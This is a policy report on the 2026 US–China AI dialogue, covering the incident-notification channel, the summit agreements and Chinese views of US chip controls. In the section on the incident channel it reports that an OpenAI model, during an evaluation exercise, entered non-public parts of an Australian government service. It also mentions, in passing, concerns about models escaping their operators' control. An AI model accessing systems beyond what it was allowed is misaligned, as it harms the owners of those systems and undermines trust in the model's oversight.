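China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks on 19 May, when the White House had not yet formally announced them, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke broadly of developing and governing AI for everyone's benefit, while Bessent had told CNBC about a narrower "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

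Trump sounded less sure, telling Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but that it was hard for competitors to agree on them.

Four months then passed without a meeting on AI. In July former officials were still arguing for one, saying it would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Neither government appears to have explained the delay. The chip controls probably did not cause it, since the first H200s reached China that August. Trump's doubts about guardrails are a more likely cause, and both governments may have wanted to save an announcement for Xi's visit to Washington.

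### The New York exchange and Xi's state visit

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York for the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, is mostly about trade and has one sentence on AI. Four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times. Beijing therefore seems to have treated it as the start of a new series rather than the second Geneva round that Wang and Sullivan had agreed on in 2024.

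The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Three days later, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a global version. He also asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and for ways for governments to check each other's commitments, Roytburg reported. Amodei, one of the best-known supporters of the chip controls, was therefore asking for more international cooperation than the US government had proposed.

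Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control. This is compatible with Trump's post only if Xi thought existing policies were enough to do that.

The agreement on AI seems to have come together late. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced the new dialogue in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that a person involved in the negotiations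 on the Chinese side said time had been very short and the governments would take up specific issues in November.

### The American and Chinese versions

The two governments described the agreement in nearly identical terms. The table compares their passages on AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
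| Scope | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| Chip controls | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Head of the dialogue | Not named | Not named |

The two governments' statements agree more closely than in 2023, when only the White House said the talks would deal with risk. The Chinese text now mentions risks, and the American text mentions benefits. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing kept the old term, even in its name for the dialogue.

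Officials on each side still stressed different things afterwards. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, was more concerned with limiting it and wrote that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

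The Chinese passage does not mention chips, whereas the Chinese readout of the 2024 Geneva meeting recorded a protest about American restrictions. Beijing was still interested in the subject, as Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests that week. The setting may explain the difference. In Geneva the Chinese delegates had one day with the Americans and only AI on the agenda, so they complained about chips there. In New York they could have raised chips as a trade dispute and used the AI discussion for other subjects. This is only a guess, because nobody has published an account of the conversation.

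The negotiators had also changed. In Geneva, US officials from the National Security Council and the State Department met the head of a Chinese foreign ministry department, while in New York, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He. More senior officials can settle more on the spot, but Bessent and He were there mainly for trade, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether they brought anyone who knew how to test a model. The arrangement also ties the AI talks to the trade relationship, so a new tariff fight could interrupt them even if neither side had a complaint about AI.

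### The agenda for November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda on 10 November, in remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command of the technology. He also said there should be "no illusions" about their differences.

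The Chinese government published no comparable list, but Yuyuan Tantian suggested three subjects in early October:

- The two countries would define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one.
- They would place AI governance in a wider framework, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

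Incident reports are the clearest overlap between the American and Chinese lists. The last item on the Chinese list would be hard for Washington to accept, given Kratsios's objection to global governance. China was already building its own framework for global governance. In July it had launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

The Chinese delegates in Geneva had reportedly dismissed runaway AI as academic. But two years later Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the Chinese state, called for rules on models that escape their operators' control, while the American president was arguing against new guardrails. Yuyuan Tantian does not speak for the negotiators, though, and Beijing risks little by publicly calling for rules while Trump is rejecting them.

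Testing before release may be the next difficult subject. In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri points out that a warning channel works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and says that an idea that has become American policy stands in the way. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices would fall short of this because neither government would have to require anything of its companies.

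### How the incident channel might work

A recent accident shows how the channel could be used. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its staff might have taken the intrusion for American espionage. The US government could have used the channel to explain that a test had gone wrong and which systems to check. The Chinese government would still have had to decide whether to believe this, since a government that was spying could give the same explanation.

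By mid-November, the threshold for using the channel was still undefined, and neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what the other side should do after a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argued that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

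The security framing could discourage the two countries from sharing information about AI failures. If a Chinese company lost control of a model, it would have to tell Beijing, and Beijing would have to tell Washington. If American officials then used the report as evidence that Chinese AI is dangerous and needs tighter chip controls, Beijing would have a reason not to report the next incident. American companies may likewise not want Beijing to know about their failures. A promise not to use reports in this way might help, but neither government has announced one.

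### The Shenzhen summit and the missing round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to Xinhua, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

AsiaOne reported that Bessent named an agreement on military AI as one of the main achievements of the trip, but described it in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke only of "major" military actions. The difference matters in cases such as a drone picking its own target, which is a military decision but would hardly count as a major action. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Beijing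 has not publicly confirmed either version.

It is unclear whether officials held the AI round promised for November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, EconoTimes reported. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin still described the round as due that month. No public report says that it took place, who attended or what came of it. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the next exchange.

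No separate round seems to have taken place by the summit, though the evidence is slight. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that a new trade board had met by video six days earlier. Since the ministry publicised a video call about tariffs, it would probably have mentioned an AI meeting too.

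If the round did slip, the delay would fit the argument made by critics of the controls. The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips three days before the summit, in the month when the round was due. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new restrictions as a test of the improved relationship. But the analysts also mentioned an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington, either of which could have delayed a meeting. And Xi still asked for more coordination on AI at the summit, after the rule was announced.

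### Why the talks returned

Beijing had wanted official talks for some time, so the main question is why Washington agreed. Anthropic's Mythos model is the explanation that best fits the dates, since the company announced it only weeks before the leaders agreed to talk. Bessent mentioned Mythos in the same CNBC answer where he said the two countries would discuss guardrails.

Mythos also gave Washington a reason to talk to China in particular. American officials could ask Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no such influence over Chinese developers. If those developers were only months behind, one of them might soon build something similar and release it for anyone to download. Criminals could then use the Chinese model even if American models were kept secure. This risk fits Bessent's stated aim for the talks.

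However, a leaders' summit was already approaching, and AI might have reached the agenda without Mythos. The trade truce made such summits possible. It dates from talks in Kuala Lumpur in 2025, and the governments have extended it until 10 January 2027, according to Ng. The truce explains why Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and why economic officials took charge of AI. But it doesn't explain why the governments added AI to consultations about tariffs and investment, since it had held for about half a year before they agreed to that.

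Bessent himself attributed the talks to the American lead in AI, and doubted that the same talks would happen if China were ahead. He may have meant that China would then see no need to talk, or that the United States would be too worried to. Only the first reading would support the idea that the lead gave the United States leverage. Trump said Xi had been "very surprised" by how well the United States was doing, which would support Bessent's explanation if it were true, but Trump was boasting at the time. The United States had also been ahead when the earlier talks lapsed, so the lead can explain their return only if something about it had changed, and the obvious candidate is again Mythos.

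The easing of chip sales explains the return of talks less well. Washington reopened sales of the H20 chip ten months before the May summit and of the H200 four months before it, but no AI talks followed either decision at the time. Beijing discouraged purchases of both chips, so it is unlikely to have seen the sales as a great favour.

Chinese concern about extreme risks had been growing since 2024, but too gradually to explain why the governments agreed in May 2026 rather than a year earlier. This concern probably had more effect on what Beijing was willing to discuss, since Xi was now raising human control of AI himself.

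### What the return means for the two claims

Beijing announced the new dialogue before the White House did, and agreed in September to continue it. This contradicts the strongest version of the critics' charge, that the chip controls had made Beijing unwilling to discuss AI safety with Washington. The security framing did not prevent the talks either. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent, the official running the talks, said American companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

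A weaker claim may still be true, that the controls limit what the two governments can achieve together. They have agreed on little so far, and experts give mistrust as one reason. Kyle Chan of Brookings warned that mistrust could hinder even limited exchanges of technical information, according to EconoTimes. But the White House had wanted little more than what was agreed.

The return does not prove the leverage claim either, because Beijing gave up nothing by agreeing to talks it had wanted for years. Any effect of the controls is also hard to isolate, because Washington tightened and eased them within the same year and a half as the trade truce and Mythos. A Chinese commitment that required a real sacrifice, such as holding back a powerful open-weight model, would be better evidence, but the agreements announced in 2026 contain no such commitment.

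## How Chinese officials and scholars read the controls

Chinese officials, scholars and AI companies often object to the chip controls, and many also dislike American talk of an AI race or a Chinese threat. They rarely object to AI safety or to the people who campaign for it. The clearest exception is the commerce ministry's attack on Amodei's September 2026 essay. There is strong evidence that the controls caused resentment and some evidence that they made Chinese experts doubt American motives, but little evidence that Beijing sees AI safety in general as a way to contain China. China's own safety work grew while the controls were in force.

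Much of this evidence consists of public statements to foreigners, and the speakers have a reason to sound cooperative. Western collections of these statements add further bias. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence, so it probably includes few discouraging remarks. Texts for Chinese readers and accounts of private conversations are more reliable but scarce.

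### Officials

Xi introduced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the same month Washington tightened its chip controls. The initiative, a short statement of principles, asked countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", as Sheehan noted in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). It also opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to obstruct other countries' AI. An expert committee at China's science ministry had used almost the same words about human control in September 2021, before the chip controls began.

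In January 2025, days after Washington added Zhipu to the Entity List and issued the AI Diffusion Framework, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to MIRI, he warned that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He said China was ready to help write robust rules through the United Nations.

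Xi combined the two themes again at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he asked for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. In the same part of the speech, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" (Chinese government, 2026).

Chinese policy also treats AI as a security matter. When the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety in July 2024, they put the call in a section on national security risks, as Sheehan points out. Xi's objection was narrower than a rejection of all security treatment of AI. He also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", which fits a complaint about American rules that count Chinese AI among the dangers. Xi may also mean something different by "control"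 than an American safety researcher would. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of the speech, cautions that the word can refer to political control or cybersecurity in Chinese policy.

Chinese officials had to respond to a new American restriction in the week of the Shenzhen summit. On 16 November 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries would affect the meeting. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive circles in AI, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian. The next day, her colleague Guo Jiakun called the new American rule on chips and remote access "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two governments' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

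Guo accused Washington of abusing the concept of national security, not AI safety. He promised to protect China's interests but did not threaten the AI dialogue. Two days later, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI risks. In late September, soon after the summit in Washington, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had similarly combined a warning against an "iron curtain" around AI with a call for the two countries to install "guardrails and brakes" together (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026).

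The commerce ministry's response to Amodei was different because it targeted a safety advocate. But his essay also asked for tighter chip controls, so the ministry's anger doesn't show how it would have reacted if he had proposed only a slowdown.

### Policy scholars

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, has come close to calling AI safety a possible pretext. During Trump's May visit, she wrote in the state newspaper China Daily that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification" for restrictions (*Shared safety responsibility*, Cai 2026). She was worried about governments treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of skilled people as security problems.

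In that sentence, Cai warns about what could happen without claiming that it already has. Her list leaves out chips, and she doesn't mention safety advocates. Just before that sentence, she names risks that the two countries could discuss, including cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and the use of AI in nuclear command. She accepts much of the safety agenda but wants to limit what Washington can do in the name of safety.

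Her conditions would still make a binding agreement difficult. She wrote that China could exchange testing methods and agree on shared terms for risks, but would not accept one country's test results as an international standard. She also rejected "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". A treaty that limited AI development would probably need some inspections so that each government could check the other's compliance. The chip controls may have hardened this refusal, but they are probably not its only cause, since American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either.

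In August, Cai gave Chinese readers a similar account in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026), which makes it less likely that she had softened her views for foreigners. She said that Anthropic emphasizes the safety of frontier models more than other companies do, and that it supports strict chip controls because it values America's strategic advantage above short-term revenue. She presented this as one of several positions in Silicon Valley, alongside Nvidia's wish to keep selling chips. She did not question Anthropic's motives, although the June commentary from her own university had.

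Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar from the dialogue with Brookings, objects most to the language of a race. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) wrote that if people interpret every advance as one country's gain and the other's loss, safety cooperation "becomes politically difficult precisely when it is most necessary". But she also reported that unofficial talks had quietly continued, on subjects including loss of control.

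In September, Xiao made a more practical request in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), asking both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington did the opposite in November with its rule on remote access. Xiao had said that restraint would help the talks, but she had not said that China would refuse to talk without it.

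She also partly blamed Beijing, writing that it had not published a clear agenda for the dialogue and so left the Americans to shape much of it. She described distrust of American AI in China, where a national database of software flaws listed a "backdoor" in Claude and Alibaba banned its staff from using it. She objected to policies that treat China's AI as the threat, but she welcomed two American policy documents from June that put AI safety within a national security framework, because they showed that Washington was taking the subject seriously.

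Other prominent scholars seem to have said less about the controls in 2026. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed joint work on terrorist misuse and on AI agents that escape control. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, argued in May that loss of control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast the danger was growing. The newsletter mentions no complaint about chips from any of the three, but it may have left such complaints out because it covers safety.

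Fu does disagree with some safety advocates, though not over containment. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that in February 2025 she answered Bengio's warnings about open-weight models by arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find. China has many of the leading open models, so she would have reason to make this argument even without US chip restrictions.

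The most direct statement that the controls harm cooperation comes from *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference. It argues that some countries' export controls and "technological blockades" reflect a zero-sum mindset that weakens countries' ability and willingness to take part in safety governance. This is more than a government talking point, since Zeng Yi is one of China's best-known voices on extreme AI risks and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the report, works at Cambridge. But the report names no country that has withdrawn from safety governance, and China itself was joining more safety discussions at the time.

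### Scientists and companies

The best evidence from Chinese companies comes from private conversations in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, found that the chip controls and the Entity List had overtaken tariffs as the main grievance. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that several people argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more compute, because labs short of compute are more likely to cut corners on testing.

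This argument supports the critics better than most official statements do, because it ties the chip controls directly to doubts about whether the US is sincere about safety. It is also convenient for people who want chips. A lab that got more chips would not have to spend the extra compute on testing, and Graylin reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of obeying regulations, which they already find burdensome. He does not say how many people made the argument, and his co-author, Triolo, is a leading critic of the controls.

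The people Graylin met were willing to cooperate, but they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Their most common request was for Washington to take companies off its restriction lists, which they saw as an easy way to show good faith. Graylin thought that proposals about runaway AI would get little support, but that joint work against criminals and terrorists might succeed. His contacts near the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. This suggests that a lack of interest in runaway AI remains an obstacle whatever happens to the controls.

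Some company leaders discuss extreme risks in public. Xiao writes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (now called Z.ai), have stressed safety evaluation as AI approaches human-level abilities. Tang still speaks about the subject although his company is on the Entity List.

China's senior scientists have been blunter. Singer and colleagues report that Andrew Yao, the IDAIS co-founder, told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity was creating a far more powerful species and would "be eliminated" if it did nothing. In a 2026 interview in Pekingnology, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the government, complained that there was little reason to expect more from the United States on AI governance at present. He was disappointed that Washington was doing too little about safety, which is nearly the opposite of suspecting it of using safety to hold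 China back.

Surveys add little evidence about how Chinese officials see the chip controls. In April 2024, before the Geneva talks, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Students at these universities may later run China's labs and ministries, but their optimism about AI doesn't show what today's negotiators think of the controls.

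### Chinese writing about American pretexts

Chinese commentators do accuse Washington of inventing pretexts, but the pretexts they cite are usually national security or the "China threat". Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, said some Americans portray China's AI industry as a danger to justify containment, according to East View Press' *AI for Good*. Li's complaint is close to the critics' objection to the security framing and would fit parts of Anthropic's May paper, but Li was talking about "certain individuals" in general.

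State media mostly direct their criticism at targets other than AI safety. After the Geneva talks, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quoted Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, who said Washington tended to weaponise AI to suppress China's development. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences blamed hardliners in the US government. In March 2025, the newspaper's *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative in the West?* ridiculed Pentagon officials and think tank experts. Global Times would have been a natural place for Beijing to denounce AI safety as a plot against China, so its focus on other targets suggests that Beijing did not see it that way.

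Chinese technology media have even been kind to some of the advocates. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. All four discussed US–China rivalry, and one, Amodei's January essay, called the Chinese Communist Party a threat. The study found that 85 percent of the Chinese pieces took no position on the essays, and a popular technology account called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

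The Chinese response to Amodei's essay was neutral in tone, probably because many readers never saw what he had written about China. Only 18 percent of the pieces on the essay mentioned US–China competition, and a leading financial news site published an almost complete translation that left out the paragraph on the Chinese Communist Party. One researcher thinks editors probably censored themselves. If so, they would also have avoided attacking Amodei's views on China, since that would have meant repeating them. The neutral tone is therefore weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks. Officials and specialists can also read the original essays in full, since they are freely available in China.

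### China's safety work under the controls

China took several steps on AI safety in the same months that Washington tightened its restrictions.

| Period | American restrictions | Chinese steps on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2023 | Washington tightens the chip controls | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on risks from advanced AI |
| December 2024 | Washington lists 140 companies and restricts memory chips | Seventeen Chinese AI companies publish safety commitments |
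| January to March 2025 | Washington lists Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of AI | China launches its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
| April 2025 | Washington bans exports of the H20 | A Politburo session on AI warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges" |

China's counterpart to the foreign institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of AI. At its launch in Paris in February 2025, it called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could endanger humanity. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. At the time, it had no visible staff or budget of its own, did not test models and had a website only in English. Its Chinese name puts development before safety. The association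 is therefore weak evidence that China's leaders fear extreme risks. It is better evidence that they did not see safety discussions as a trap, since they would then have been less keen to join them.

The testing has more substance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which covers hundreds of tests of language models and other systems, and its director has described a method for checking models and AI agents throughout their development. In Beijing, Zeng's institute works on catastrophic risks and on agents that act without supervision. Triolo describes both institutions' work in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* and thinks Chinese experts can now contribute far more to international work than in early 2025. But he found little sign that the Shanghai laboratory can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to let it test their models before release.

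China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the safety commitments signed by 17 companies probably refer to political security first. Ten of those companies helped with an official safety standard that requires developers to test chatbots with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. Violations of "core socialist values" come first among the standard's 31 risks, and one set of sample questions treats support for democracy in Taiwan as a threat to national unity.

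This is a fair warning against counting every Chinese document on AI *anquan* as progress, but it doesn't explain everything. Sheehan notes that the party placed its 2024 call for safety oversight alongside food safety and biosecurity, and dealt with online content in a separate section. Chinese work on extreme risks has grown, although the binding rules still focus on political content.

The chip controls clearly did not stop this growth, but there is no good reason to think they caused it. ChatGPT appeared only weeks after the first controls, and Sheehan traces the surge of Chinese interest to its release. If the people Graylin met are right about testing, Chinese labs might have done more safety work with more compute. Nobody has measured how much the labs spend on safety work.

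### Distrust that predates the controls

McGuire's alternative explanation is that Beijing distrusted limits on weapons and technology long before 2022. The history of arms control supports him. China denounced the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 as a fraud that would protect the existing powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the following year. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992 and signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, soon after its last test. If Beijing took the same approach to AI, it would resist limits until it had the technology it wanted, even if it could buy any chip Nvidia made.

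Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat the Party doctrine that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and that officials have long feared other countries would write the rules without them. Sheehan also found that Chinese leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind in AI as about its dangers. They had that worry before the chip controls, which made it more urgent.

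The same history is awkward for McGuire's own strategy of keeping China far behind in AI. China accepted nuclear limits after it had built and tested its weapons, which suggests that it may become more willing to accept limits on AI as it catches up. The nuclear comparison may also be a poor one. China Daily reported that James Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, said in October 2026 that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. Neither reason depends on old grievances or on chips.

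Old distrust also cannot explain why Chinese officials and media treat some Western safety advocates much better than others. Senior officials welcomed the IDAIS scientists, including Bengio and Russell, when they proposed strict red lines for AI. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the risk of human extinction with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. AI Frontiers reports that a widely republished Chinese commentary stressed Sanders's idea of a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. Yet when Amodei proposed a slowdown along with tighter chip controls, the commerce ministry attacked him.

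This contrast is some of the best evidence for the critics, because it suggests that Beijing can tolerate proposals to limit AI but reacts badly when they come with measures against China. But it is based on only a handful of cases, and the advocates differ in other ways. Bengio and Russell are academics and Sanders is a critic of American technology companies, whereas Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers and was asking Washington to act against them.
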